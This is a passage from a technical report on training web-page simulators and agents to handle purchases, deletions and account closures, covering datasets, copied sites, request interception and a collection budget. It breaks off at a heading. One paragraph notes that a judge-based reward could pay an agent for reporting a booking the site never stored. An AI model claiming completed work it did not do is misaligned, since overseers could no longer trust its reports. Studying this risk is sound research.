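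The training pairs also contrast only different actions, not the same action under different server conditions, so a simulator could do well on them without learning that a shop sometimes refuses an order. Its prompt tells it to commit to one specific prediction without hedging.

### What researchers have recorded so far

WebArena's five sites are a shop, a store's administration pages, a forum, a GitLab site and a map. VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks depend on images, has a shop, a forum and a classified ads site. An agent can place orders in the shops, and administration pages normally let staff delete products and cancel orders.

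*WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulator on WebArena and used it to generate practice recordings for an agent. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained simulators for several text environments, including WebShop, a simplified shop built from real product data. The table compares these data sets with the sandbox recordings used to train WMA and Dreamer-7B.

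| Data set | How the collector chose actions | Amount | Orders, deletions and account changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, WebArena | GPT-4o-mini followed 870 synthetic instructions | 14,200 transitions | Possible, no count |
| Gu and colleagues, VisualWebArena | Random crawling | 25,000 interactions on each of three sites | Possible, no count |
| Gao and colleagues, WebArena | Random exploration | About 7,000 examples for the agent; no figure for the simulator | Possible, no count |
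| Li and colleagues, WebShop | GPT-4o followed shopping tasks | 70,000 trajectories | Purchases only, no count in the main text |

Chae and colleagues had a language model write the 870 instructions because WebArena provides only test tasks. They collected up to five attempts at each instruction, which works out to about three transitions per attempt. Few attempts therefore probably contributed a whole checkout, although the recordings may have been longer before the researchers removed repeated pairs of page and action. That filter could also have removed useful evidence. If an agent clicked "Place order" twice from the same page and the shop accepted one order and refused the other, the filter would presumably have kept only one result.

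The collecting agent was also fairly weak. On the benchmark's own tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 9.4% without a simulator when limited to five actions. An agent that usually fails will seldom reach the last step of an order, even when instructed to place one. Chae and colleagues used the live OpenStreetMap site for the map because route search didn't work in the self-hosted copy, so some of WMA's WebArena data came from a site that researchers couldn't reset.

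When Gu and colleagues ran their crawler on VisualWebArena, they kept the filter for "potentially harmful data", and they don't mention resetting the sites between crawls. If these crawls were about eight steps long, like those on the open web, the 25,000 interactions came from about 3,200 crawls. With 50 possible actions per page, the earlier formula for random crawling gives at most one or two purchases, even if a purchase took only three clicks. Running the crawler in a sandbox removed the danger but did little to make a purchase more likely.

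The additional training raised the agent's success rate on VisualWebArena from 21.9% to 23.2%, or from 51 to 54 of 233 tasks. Two of the extra successes were on the classified-advertisement site, one was in the shop and none were on the forum. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance, and Gu and colleagues don't say whether any of the three involved an order or another change on the server.

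Gao and colleagues don't publish the size of their simulator's training set. The 7,000 examples in the table are the agent's training data for predicting page changes. In one printed example, clicking "Submit" only opens a form for a new post, so searching this data for button names would overcount posts.

Gao and colleagues' method for generating practice recordings also loses changes made on the server. The system stores each simulated page under its web address and reuses it whenever the agent visits that address again. If an agent views "My orders", buys a book and returns, it will see the old list, without the book. The method also trains the agent to correct a bad step by going back to the previous page. Going back works after opening the wrong link, but it doesn't cancel an order. An agent that learned this habit only in the simulator might treat a purchase as something it can undo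 by going back.

Li and colleagues probably recorded the most purchases by far. GPT-4o completed 29.4% of WebShop tasks in their tests, and completing a task requires buying a suitable product. At that rate, 70,000 trajectories would contain about 20,500 successful purchases, plus purchases of the wrong product, since they kept failed attempts. But these purchases are very simple. *MemWM* (2026), which tests a simulator on the same shop, lists the shop's actions as searching, opening products, choosing options, moving between pages and buying. The customer has no account or card, and buying ends the episode, so the data contains no declined payments or later pages listing the order.

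Li and colleagues' two trained simulators predicted the next WebShop page exactly in 79.1% and 77.2% of cases, while general models given only instructions or a few examples reached between 46% and 66%. Agents succeeded in 21.8% of tasks in one simulator and 26.4% in the other. When the researchers replayed the same actions in the real WebShop, the success rates were 20.1% and 23.0%. The simulators overestimated success by about two to three points, far less than in the Diplomacy experiments. The failed attempts in the training data may have helped, but WebShop also has no banks or rival customers to cause hidden refusals.

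Li and colleagues suggest that such simulators can prevent irreversible failures by checking high-stakes actions before an agent takes them. In WebShop, the irreversible action is buying, and their training data contains many purchases. Their result is encouraging for actions that a sandbox has recorded many times, but it provides no evidence about unrecorded ones.

### A coverage plan for one shop

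Ordinary tasks and random clicks can miss rare actions, so a researcher who wants them in the log should list them and carry out each one deliberately. The plan below covers six destructive actions at Harrow Lane Books. For each action, the researcher also records an attempt that ends in a server error and one in which the customer backs out at the last moment.

| Action | Accepted result | Refusals and delays | Outcomes, with error and backing out |
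|---|---|---|---|
| Place an order with a saved card | Order confirmed | Card declined; bank asks for approval; item sold out | 6 |
| Send store credit as a gift card | Gift card sent | Too little credit; invalid recipient | 5 |
| Start a non-refundable yearly subscription | Subscription active | Card declined; customer already subscribed | 5 |
| Cancel an order for a discounted book | Order cancelled | Parcel already sent | 4 |
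| Delete a wish list | List gone | None | 3 |
| Close the account | Account closed | Parcel in transit; wrong password | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 28 |

A simulator that saw each outcome once might memorise a particular customer's name or balance. The researcher therefore prepares ten test customers with different orders and balances, and three designs of the shop with different layouts and button texts. This gives 30 starting states, and the number of recordings is

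$$28 \text{ outcomes} \times 30 \text{ starting states} = 840$$

Of the 840 recordings, 180 show completed destructive actions, 300 show refusals or delays, 180 show server errors, and 180 show a customer backing out. Saving the next five pages after each one would add another 4,200 transitions to the log. The number 30 is a guess, since nobody has measured how many varied examples a simulator needs for each outcome. Keeping one of the three designs out of training would leave 280 recordings for testing whether the simulator can handle an unfamiliar page.

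Setting up each condition directly greatly reduces the amount of data a researcher has to collect. In the hypothetical checkout from the earlier section, 2% of orders fail because the item is out of stock. A researcher would have to place about 1,500 ordinary orders to record 30 of these failures, but only 30 if they set the stock to zero before each one.

However, the log then no longer reflects how often each result occurs. In the plan, the shop accepts 30 of 150 attempted orders, or 20%, compared with 80% in the invented checkout. A simulator trained on these recordings without correction would predict far too many refusals. The researcher should therefore record an estimate of the real rates beside the data, so that training can weight each outcome correctly.

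Making all 840 recordings would take roughly four and a half hours on one copy of the shop, assuming each recording loads seven pages at two seconds each. Yan and colleagues measured about 1.6 seconds to prepare a site for a WebArena task and 3 seconds to reset it, so each recording would take about 19 seconds.

The system also needs little storage if it uses copy-on-write, in which a new copy shares all existing data with the original and stores only what changes. Yan and colleagues branched off a copy of a 3.6-gigabyte shop database in 0.054 seconds this way, compared with 4.772 seconds without it. Each new copy added about 0.11 megabytes of storage, while a full copy took 3.67 gigabytes. Keeping all 840 branches for later checks would take about 92 megabytes plus whatever each action changed, compared with about three terabytes for full copies.

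Most of the work is setting up the conditions for each outcome. Someone has to write a simulated bank that can decline a card or ask for approval, a way to make the server fail at the right moment, and rules for parcels and store credit. Sequences of actions add to this work. Recording every pair of consecutive outcomes would take 28 × 28 × 30 = 23,520 recordings, many of them impossible, such as placing an order after closing the account. It makes more sense to record a few sequences that customers really follow, such as placing an order, cancelling it and checking the refund.

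A simulator trained on logs from one shop mainly learns about that shop. Repeating the plan in 100 shops would give 84,000 recordings, slightly fewer than the 94,001 set-task trajectories in WebWorld's training data. Recording them would take about 18 days on one machine, or less with several copies running at once. Building 100 shops whose rules and refusals resemble those of real shops would take more work.

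## How faithfully copied and generated websites reproduce payments and deletions

Building the 100 shops in that plan has become fairly cheap. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can produce a working website from screenshots or a visit to the original. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, spent an average of $3.60 and 83.5 minutes per site. Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ShopGym*, spent about $60 per online shop. Getting the rules right is much harder, because a replica does what its builder thinks the real site does, and the builder has usually seen only the public pages.

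Researchers built the sites discussed here to train or test agents, but the sites could also supply recordings of purchases and deletions for training a simulator. Whether a simulator would learn the right outcomes from those recordings depends on where each site's behaviour came from.

### What the public pages leave out

A coding agent that visits Harrow Lane Books without an account or a card can see the products, the cart and perhaps an empty payment form. It has to invent what happens after the customer clicks "Place order". The table lists rules it would probably miss. The last column is a guess about what a coding agent would write without special instructions, because nobody appears to have surveyed this.

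| What a real shop may do | Why the builder misses it | What a simple replica probably does |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the bank to approve the card | The bank decides, outside the site | Accepts any card number in the right format |
| Hold a suspicious order for a fraud check | Shops keep these rules secret | Confirms every order at once |
| Refund returns within 30 days, after staff inspect them | The policy page states the period, but staff handle returns in private software | Shows the policy page without a working refund |
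| Email a confirmation link that the customer must open | The email arrives outside the site | Announces an email that never arrives |
| Close an account now and erase the data a month later | The builder would have to delete an account and wait | Deletes the customer's record immediately |
| Let some staff cancel orders and others only view them | The builder would need several accounts with different roles | Gives every logged-in user the same powers |

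A replica can show the right page after a deletion but handle the underlying data incorrectly. Suppose a coding agent writes the account deletion for Harrow Lane Books from a screenshot of the settings page, which warns that closing an account is permanent. The agent's code deletes the customer's row in the database and displays "Your account is closed", just as the real site does. But the real shop keeps the customer's 27 past orders for its tax records, whereas the replica may delete them or crash when a member of staff opens one. A log of the click alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

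### Shops that stop at the cart

Savadikar and colleagues, most of whom work at the e-commerce company Shopify, use one set of agents to explore a real shop and write an anonymous description of its menus, filters, cart and policies. Other agents then write the code for a new shop from this description alone, with invented brands and products.

Their published example describes a cookware shop. The exploring agents had eight tasks, covering the home page, cart, menus, search, filters, product pages, footer and pop-ups. The description of the cart mentions a free shipping banner and notes that customers enter discount codes at the checkout rather than in the cart, but it ends at the "Checkout" button. The example also records a refund policy page and a badge promising 30-day returns, so a shop built from it can advertise refunds without any way to issue them.

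Savadikar and colleagues disabled login and replaced the checkout with a mock version, partly to prevent real purchases and access to real accounts. Their shopping tasks end once the cart contains the right items, and some include an instruction not to click any checkout button. They list checkout, payment, pages behind a login and everything after a purchase among the things their tasks don't cover. Recordings from these shops would therefore show many carts being filled but no orders being placed, much like the live-site logs.

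### Websites rebuilt from screenshots

Chae, who also led the work on the WMA simulator, and his co-authors give a coding agent only screenshots of a real website. The agent writes the pages, the program behind them, a database filled with realistic data, and a Python toolkit that reads the database directly. It opens its site in a browser, compares it with the screenshots, reports bugs and fixes them. The researchers instruct the agent to make the site "functionally and visually identical" to the original, but the screenshots show only what the site looks like, so the agent has to rely on its general training for how the site works.

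The toolkit checks whether an agent has completed a task. For "find the cheapest apartment in Columbus", a short program looks up the answer in the database and compares it with the agent's. Chae, Park and Ritter generated 7,400 such tasks for 149 sites and rated 1,528 of them hard, meaning they require logging in and making substantial changes to the site's data.

They write that the toolkit excludes payment flows, authentication and personal information, but their printed instructions to the coding agent ask for a toolkit that includes authentication. The example tasks involve signing in, saving products and, on a copy of U-Haul's site, creating an account and adding items to a cart, but none involves placing an order. If the toolkit has no access to payments, it can't check tasks that end in one, so the task set probably contains few or none of them.

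Four graduate students checked a sample of sites and tasks and found that the automatic check judged an attempt correctly for 76% of tasks. The most common errors occurred because resetting the database didn't recreate the same random data. A researcher who reset such a site between recordings might unknowingly start the next recording with a different customer.

### Marked events and a constrained writer

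*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent websites of a given kind, such as a shop, a bank or a government office, instead of copying particular ones. Each site has 15 to 30 pages. Ordinary actions such as scrolling, following a link or opening a menu run as fixed code. Clicks that change stored data, such as adding to a cart or submitting an order, have a marker that lists the conditions for the action and the database fields it may read and write.

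When an agent triggers a marker, a language model called the state writer proposes a change to the database, and a program checks the proposal. For a marker m, the site accepts a change δ only if it belongs to the set

$$U_m(s,a)=\{\delta:\ \mathrm{pre}_m(s,a)=1,\ \ \mathrm{RW}(\delta)\subseteq R_m\cup W_m,\ \ b\oplus\delta\models D,\ \ \mathrm{Inv}(s\oplus\delta)=1\}$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and pre_m is the marker's condition. RW(δ) is the set of fields the change δ reads or writes, which must be among the permitted fields R_m and W_m. The database after the change, b ⊕ δ, must fit its schema D, the rules for what each field can contain. Inv stands for rules that apply to the whole site, such as those about permissions.

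Suppose Harrow Lane Books worked this way and a customer ordered the last copy of a book. The program would accept a change that adds the order, empties the cart and reduces the stock from one to zero. If the site's rules forbid negative stock, it would reject a change that reduces the stock to minus one. It would also reject a change that erases the customer's saved addresses, because the order marker has no permission to write to them.

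A change that records a declined payment could pass the same checks if the database has a field for it. The checks determine which outcomes are allowed, and the language model picks one of them. That model probably has the same optimism bias as web world models.

If the program rejects a change, the site keeps its previous state and shows no error message, and the agent loses some reward. A real shop would usually say that the book has sold out. A simulator trained on recordings of these rejections would learn that refused orders leave the page unchanged, but a filter like WebWorld's would delete those recordings.

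The markers are still useful for data collection because each one identifies the click that changes data on the server and the fields it may alter. A researcher could use them to find most purchases and deletions in a log without guessing from button text. In the published examples, markers cover submitting an order, updating a profile, creating a post and submitting an application, but not closing an account.

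### Copies with logins and bookings

According to *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the REAL benchmark (Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides copies of 11 real websites that behave the same way on every run and keep the changes an agent makes, and the agent starts already logged in. *WebHarbor* introduces a collection of 153 copied sites with 3,518 tasks. In most of its account-related tasks, the agent has to log in itself.

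The team starts with tasks and builds the parts of a site that those tasks need. For the 15 sites in the WebVoyager benchmark, it used existing tasks, which mostly involve looking things up. For the other sites, volunteers identified the main functions, a language model expanded these into possible workflows using its knowledge of common web services, and the volunteers edited the workflows. Many of the bookings and purchases in the collection are therefore based on a language model's general knowledge of such sites, checked by people who know sites of that kind.

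Coding agents visit the real site in a browser and write the copy, which stores its data in a small database. Reviewers compare it with the original, carry out every task and send back a list of faults, usually over two or three rounds of one to two hours each. In a pilot with 26 sites, reviewers found that 14 had buttons or other functions that were broken or did very little, which the coding agents had often overlooked. Order confirmations are harder to check than product pages, which a reviewer can compare in seconds, because seeing the original confirmation requires buying something on the real site.

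A language model sorted the finished tasks by type:

| Type of task | Tasks | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 2,282 | 151 |
| Transactions and bookings | 448 | 95 |
| Settings and other stored data | 527 | 119 |
| Accounts and profiles | 161 | 98 |
| Posts and messages | 100 | 46 |

Across these types, 1,117 tasks require logging in and 1,253 make a lasting change to the site's data. Of these collections, *WebHarbor* is the clearest example of agents completing transactions, though its counts don't separate payments from free bookings or show how many tasks delete something. None of the ten tasks printed in full closes an account.

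One of the printed tasks shows how a copy simplifies other people's part in a transaction. On a copy of Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, the agent asks for quotes to get rid of ants, hires the exterminator with the most reviews, marks the work as complete and leaves a five-star review. The agent does all this in one session, so the exterminators' replies have to arrive almost immediately. Real exterminators might take a day to answer, decline the job or raise the price after an inspection.

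The coding agents are told to try empty and badly filled forms, and to make sure that a change is still there after the page reloads and that nothing else in the account has changed. The instructions don't cover declined cards, refunds that take several days or deletions with a waiting period.

### What the fidelity tests measured

Savadikar and colleagues compared seven real shops with three synthetic ones. They counted the elements a visitor can use and mapped each shop as a graph of states linked by actions. A state is a page or a version of a page, such as one with a menu open, and each link is an action that leads from one state to another.

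| Average per shop | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the accessibility tree | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Fields to fill in | 25 | 29 |
| Clickable elements | 1,724 | 1,494 |
| Drop-down lists and similar choices | 49 | 42 |
| Links between states | 314 | 188 |
| Links leading out of each state | 13 | 7.6 |

The real and synthetic shops both averaged between 22 and 24 states, but the synthetic ones had 40% fewer links between states. Savadikar and colleagues attribute this mainly to deliberately leaving out marketing pages and external links. They also note that the synthetic shops weren't copies of the seven real ones, and that groups this small give only rough averages.

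The comparison is reasonable evidence that the shops are about as complicated to browse as real ones, but it doesn't show whether placing an order works as it would in a real shop. A shop where "Place order" always succeeds can have as many buttons and links as one whose bank declines 8% of cards.

To compare agents' behaviour, the group also built close copies of three real shops. GPT-5 succeeded in 72.7% of its attempts on the originals and 72.4% on the copies, and took about 13 steps on both. It found the returns policy in 44.4% of attempts on the real shops and 66.7% on the copies, which have shorter policy pages. In 26.8% of matched attempts, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Some of that disagreement would also appear between two attempts on the same shop, because an agent doesn't act identically each time. All of these tasks stopped before the checkout.

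In a similar comparison for *WebHarbor*, four models scored 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points higher on copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the live sites, and ranked in the same order on both. The team attributes the higher scores to the copies having no outdated tasks or blocked visits. About 38% of the tasks it tried from Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live sites, ran into systems that detect automated browsers. A simulator trained only on the copies would seldom see a page that blocks the visitor.

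The graduate students who checked the rebuilt sites found that 95% of logins, 94% of sign-ups and 100% of forms worked. They were told to count a feature as working if it behaved as expected without errors, and to submit at least one form on each site. They didn't separately test checkouts or deletions, and didn't compare the results with those on the original sites.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a marked event left the database breaking one of the site's own rules. This happened after 18.7% of events on unrepaired sites and 2.8% on repaired ones. When they removed the program that checks each change, the rate rose to 14.3%, and the success rate of agents trained on those sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%. This is good evidence that the check keeps a site consistent with itself, but a consistent site can still be unrealistic, for example if an invented bank never declines a card.

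No test here compares the outcome of a purchase or deletion on a copy with the outcome on the original. Such a comparison would require at least a small sample of real transactions.

### Sites where every task can succeed

These groups' checks may also make the sites too permissive. Zhang and colleagues treat a task as defective if no short sequence of actions completes it. A repair program then adds the missing buttons, form fields, pages or database changes until one does. Repair raised the share of possible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. Chae, Park and Ritter also check that each task is possible, and then train their agents only on successful attempts. The *WebHarbor* team revises each copy until an agent can complete all of the copy's target tasks.

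This makes sense for training agents, since an agent learns nothing useful from failing because a button is missing. But the same rule can treat a realistic refusal as a fault. Suppose the task is to close an account at Harrow Lane Books while a parcel is on its way. The real shop refuses, so the task is impossible. A repair program that doesn't account for the shop's policy would add the missing steps until the account closed.

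Repairing a website resembles the success filters that developers apply to live recordings, except that it changes the website rather than the recordings. A log from a repaired site could include every attempt, successful or not, and still contain too few refused actions.

Researchers could avoid the problem by defining success differently for some tasks. If the card is declined, the correct result might be that no order exists and the agent has told the user why. *WebHarbor* already includes tasks where several items fit the request and the agent has to ask the user which one they mean. Declined payments could be handled in a similar way, but someone would first have to program the site to decline them.

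### What practice on the copies does for agents

Training agents on copied sites improves their performance on live ones. *WebHarbor* took a 4-billion-parameter agent that had already learned from recordings and trained it further by reinforcement learning on the copies. It compared the result with OpenWebRL-4B, which had the same starting agent but trained on live sites. The scores below exclude attempts that a site blocked or that failed for similar reasons.

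| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of practice | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| After practice on live sites (OpenWebRL-4B) | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| After practice on the copies | 81.2% | 70.4% |

The 3.4-point lead over OpenWebRL-4B on Online-Mind2Web may be due to chance, since it is only about six tasks if about 38% of the 300 tasks were blocked. The OpenWebRL-4B scores also come from that agent's own developers, who may have tested it when the sites were different. The gain over the starting agent is much larger, and it shows that browsing skills learned on copies carry over to real sites.

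Chae, Park and Ritter found smaller gains on 220 tasks from the same benchmark. Practice on their rebuilt sites raised the scores of two small models, Qwen3-4B from 13.2% to 20.5% and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 11.4% to 24.6%. LLaMA-3.2-3B did almost as well, at 24.1%, after training on a large collection of existing recordings.

These benchmarks contain hardly any payments or deletions. None of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks requires logging in, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 instructions explicitly asks the agent to sign in. *WebHarbor* compared three agents and classified 128 of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three as information-finding tasks. An agent's score would therefore barely change if it assumed that every card is accepted and every deletion can be undone.

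WebArena includes orders and other changes to stored data, and a program checks the final state of the site. The agent trained on the copies succeeded on 28.8% of 226 tasks, compared with 20.4% for OpenWebRL-4B and 26.1% for the starting agent. Its lead over OpenWebRL-4B was 21.4 points on transactions. This is the best evidence that practising bookings and purchases on copies helps with purchases elsewhere. But WebArena's shop is also self-hosted and has no real bank, so the result shows that the agent can fill in and submit a checkout, not that it can cope with a fraud check. In the shop as a whole, the starting agent did slightly better (36.4%) than the agent trained on the copies (32.7%), a difference of about two tasks.

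Like WebWorld and WMA, the rebuilt sites brought only small gains in that shop, though the reasons may differ. After training on them, both of Chae, Park and Ritter's models completed 4.35% of the shopping tasks in a smaller version of WebArena, up from 3.77% and 0%. On the shop's administration pages, their success rates rose more, from 6.7% to 20.0% and from 2.9% to 17.1%.

Zhang and colleagues report better transfer to WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, a set of small browser exercises. All three are controlled test environments, so these results can't show whether invented bank or government sites behave like real ones.

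The training reward is another reason for caution. *WebHarbor* includes programs that compare the database before and after each attempt and reject unwanted changes, but it trains with OpenWebRL-4B's reward to keep the comparison between them fair. Under that reward, GPT-4.1 judges the agent's final answer, so an agent that reports a successful booking could be rewarded even if the site never stored the booking. The database check would be a more suitable training reward for payments.

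Chae, Park and Ritter argue that the gap between copies and the real world is much smaller for websites than for robots, as long as the copy faithfully reproduces the site's functions and changes of state. This condition plausibly holds for searching and filtering, where the builder can see the results, but it still needs to be tested for payments and deletions.

### What a simulator could learn from them

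A simulator could learn from copied sites that changes persist. When an agent places an order on a *WebHarbor* site, the site's code saves the order in a database and shows it on later pages. Live logs lack such examples, but even a crude copy of a shop can supply them, because nearly every shop lists orders under "My orders".

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, passed the database check on 86.7% of *WebHarbor*'s test tasks. If it did equally well on the 448 transactions and bookings, one attempt at each would give roughly 390 completed transactions from up to 95 sites. Some would be free bookings, which are not destructive actions, and nearly all would be successes. Still, a log with a few hundred orders from many sites would be clearly better than one with none.

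Copied websites are much less useful for learning how often banks decline cards or how long a shop keeps a deleted account. When the coding agent that builds the copy can't see a rule, it guesses from general text, much as the simulator already does. Training the simulator on recordings of the copy would mostly make it more confident in the same guess.

More copies wouldn't solve this if the same few language models wrote all of them. A hundred shops could differ in colours, menus and products but still follow the same invented payment rules. A researcher could reduce the problem by writing the hidden rules by hand and varying them between shops. ShopGym's descriptions are text that a person can edit before the code is generated, so adding "decline this test card" or "keep closed accounts for 30 days" should take little effort. Choosing realistic rules and rates would still require evidence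 from outside the copy.

### Permission, copyright and deliberate gaps

Copying a site more accurately can also create legal problems. *WebHarbor* contains about 202,000 images, some downloaded from the original sites and others taken from public sources as similar replacements. The team acknowledges that other companies may own rights in the designs, trademarks and pictures, and asks anyone who reuses them to respect the licences. Savadikar and colleagues avoid much of this by inventing brands and products, but they warn that careless exploration of live shops could still raise privacy, copyright and terms-of-service issues.

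Chae, Park and Ritter recommend copying only sites whose owners have given permission, or using purpose-built templates. They also recommend limiting how faithfully a copy reproduces sensitive workflows, since an agent trained on an accurate copy could be better at abusing the real site. This is sensible for someone who plans to publish hundreds of copies, but a simulator most needs accurate examples of those workflows.

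A site's owner could resolve much of this tension. A company that runs online shops knows its own refund rules and deletion schedule, and can count how often its customers' cards are declined. It could build those rules into a private test copy without publishing them. Savadikar and colleagues built their shops largely from within such a company, but their published method uses only what a visitor to the shop can see.

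## Collecting the missing transitions on live sites

A simulator trained on a replica can't learn how long a real shop keeps closed accounts unless the replica's builder found out. To find out, someone has to pay for or delete something on the real site, or get the result from a person who already has. The best-documented method for collecting transitions on live sites stops just before the site changes anything.

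### Blocking the last request

Interception lets a person or an agent carry out a task on a live site up to and including the last click, while a program in the browser blocks the request that would complete it. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built this way, with 153 everyday tasks, such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live platforms. For each task, a human annotator first completes the workflow and identifies the final request by its address pattern, its method and the fields it must contain. When an agent later triggers a matching request, the program saves its contents and stops it from leaving the browser. All other requests, including those for logins and form checks, reach the site as usual.

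In the 153 human runs, the program blocked every marked request and no navigation traffic. Blocking every POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE request would be much less precise. The team checked 177,687 requests of these types, excluding final ones, and 98.6% were tracking, advertising, automated network checks or requests that only fetched data. For the same reason, an auditor who searches a log for purchases by request method alone would have to discard nearly every match.

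Interception records the page before the action, the action and the contents of the request, but not the page that follows. The site never receives the request, so it never sends the next page. The browser may show a loading symbol, a generic error message or the same checkout page. If a developer put these pages into a transition log, they would teach the simulator that "Place order" usually causes a network error. If the developer leaves them out, the record adds nothing to the simulator's training, because the training objective sums only over recorded next pages.

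A captured request is not always an attempted purchase. In one ClawBench task, the run ended while an agent buying skincare products was still typing the street address. The program recorded a match anyway, because the checkout page had already sent a draft of the order with the address, city and phone number empty.

The method also excludes many of the actions that simulators lack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues left out paid subscriptions, real payments with no safe point at which to block them, account changes they couldn't control, and workflows with several irreversible steps. They also dropped sites that require a code sent to a phone. The method would probably also exclude an account closure that the customer has to confirm through an emailed link, since blocking the first request prevents the email and letting it through changes the account.

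A blocked request is still useful for checking a replica, even without the site's reply. It contains the data the real site acts on, including fields the customer never sees, such as one that turns a single order into a monthly delivery. A builder can compare it with the request that the replica's form sends. Chrome's debugging interface, which the team used for blocking, also lets a researcher answer the request with an invented reply, and the site's own code then draws the confirmation or error page. This would give a realistic layout, but the researcher would have to know the format of the reply, and no later page would include the order.

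### Letting the action go through

Five other methods can record the page after the action. The table is based on how each one works, since nobody appears to have compared them.

| Method | What it records | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway accounts | Deleted lists and addresses, closed accounts | Labour, phone numbers | Accounts with years of orders or a large balance |
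| Cheap or refundable orders | Confirmations, cancellations, refunds | Goods, delivery, the seller's time | Expensive orders and the fraud checks they trigger |
| Payment test modes and staging sites | Approved and declined payments on demand | The owner's cooperation | Real banks and real refusal rates |
| Agreements with site owners | Pages together with server data | Negotiation, legal work | Sites whose owners refuse |
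| Volunteers | Real customers' orders, including failed ones | Payment, privacy work | Rare actions such as closing an account |

Deleting an empty throwaway account isn't worth recording, so the collector would first add a wish list, two addresses and a small order. They would then try to close the account once while the parcel is on its way and again after it arrives. Harrow Lane Books, the invented shop from earlier sections, would refuse the first attempt, and the collector would record that refusal, which most logs lack. However, a shop may treat a two-week-old account differently from one with 27 past orders.

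The collector can record more from a cheap order by returning to the site over the following days, because a refund may take a week to appear. To record a declined payment, the collector can use a prepaid card whose balance is too small. ClawBench gives its agents a fake card, which is less informative, because a site can often reject an invalid number without contacting a bank. Repeated attempts with invalid cards also look like a thief testing stolen numbers.

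Payment companies generally offer merchants a test mode, in which special card numbers trigger an approval, a refusal or a request for the bank's confirmation, and no money moves. Only the merchant can switch it on, usually on a staging site, which is a private copy of the shop that developers use to test changes. Unlike a replica, a staging site runs the shop's own code, so its refund and deletion rules are probably close to the real ones. As with a replica, the researcher chooses how often cards fail.

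The owner can also supply that rate. An agreement could cover a staging site, the database changes behind each page, and a summary of how many orders the shop accepts, holds and refuses. The shops that agree won't be typical, since a company that dislikes automated visitors is unlikely to sign.

### What human recordings exist

People shopping for themselves place orders every day, but the existing recordings don't show what happens next. Several groups reused Mind2Web, a set of 2,350 web tasks, as training material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues class it as read-only, so its recordings are unlikely to contain completed orders. The ClawBench team's human recordings cover all 153 tasks, but they end at the blocked request.

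Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *OPeRA*, came closer to collecting these transitions. They recruited frequent Amazon customers who planned to buy something, and asked them to install a browser extension and shop normally for four weeks. The extension saved actions, page code and screenshots. The 51 participants contributed 692 shopping sessions with 28,904 recorded actions. To protect privacy, the extension didn't record login pages, profile pages or checkout details, so the researchers counted a click on "proceed to checkout", "buy now" or "set subscription" as a purchase. People often abandon a checkout, so these clicks overstate the number of purchases, and the data contain no confirmation pages.

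*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) uses a larger data set from Amazon's traffic logs, covering 31,865 sessions by 3,526 customers who had opted into a test feature. Of these sessions, 4,432 ended in a purchase. The purchase is the last event in its session, so this data set also lacks the page that follows.

In the Amazon logs, 13.9% of sessions ended in a purchase, so a researcher would need about 7,200 sessions to record 1,000 purchases. Wang, Lu and colleagues' participants contributed about 13.6 sessions each, so collecting that many would take roughly 530 volunteers four weeks. The estimate is rough because the two groups may divide sessions differently. The volunteers would also record few account closures, and both data sets cover a single shop.

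### A budget for 200 shops

Suppose researchers want to record five destructive actions once in each of 200 shops, for a total of 1,000 recordings. In each shop, a paid worker buys a $10 gift card, places a small order and keeps the goods, places a second order and cancels it, deletes a wish list, and then closes the account. Workers cost $30 an hour, and all the prices and failure rates below are assumptions.

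| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing shops and reading their terms | 250 shops, 15 minutes each | $1,875 |
| Opening and filling accounts | 270 accounts, 20 minutes each, plus $2 each for an email address and phone number | $3,240 |
| Recording the actions | 1,100 recordings, 10 minutes each | $5,500 |
| Returning for refunds and later pages | 200 shops, 30 minutes each | $3,000 |
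| Removing personal data | 1,100 recordings, 5 minutes each | $2,750 |
| Orders kept | 220 orders at $21, including delivery | $4,620 |
| Orders cancelled | 220 orders at $21, with 90% fully refunded and the rest lost | $462 |
| Gift cards | 220 cards at $10 | $2,200 |
| Legal and ethical review | 40 hours at $250 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $33,647 |

The budget allows for one shop in five to drop out because it forbids the work in its terms, blocks the recorder or demands an identity document. It also allows for workers to repeat one recording in ten because of technical faults. Repeating an account closure requires a new account, which adds 20 accounts to the 250. A shop's refusal counts as a successful recording.

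The total is about $34 per usable recording, not counting the recording software or the shops' own costs. Labour accounts for nearly half. The researchers would also need about $11,400 up front for orders and gift cards, and they would get back about $4,200 of it. Returning the kept goods wouldn't save money. If return postage costs $7 and the extra work takes half an hour, each return would cost $22 to recover a $15 item.

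People are probably a better choice than agents for collecting these transitions. In ClawBench, the median human run took 266 seconds and nine in ten took less than about 445, so ten minutes leaves time to start the recorder and save a few later pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, succeeded on 33.3% of tasks at an average cost of $7.51 per attempt. Each success therefore cost about $23, while ten minutes of a person's time costs $5. Bot checks stopped eight of the 26 failed Sonnet runs inspected, and seven ended shortly before the final submission, although the prompt gave the agent full authority to act. Newer models would probably do better.

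A thousand recordings is a small amount of data. The earlier plan for 100 resettable shops would yield 84,000, each recorded under a chosen server condition. The live budget covers one example of each action per shop, and most of these would be successes.

### Where the courts stand

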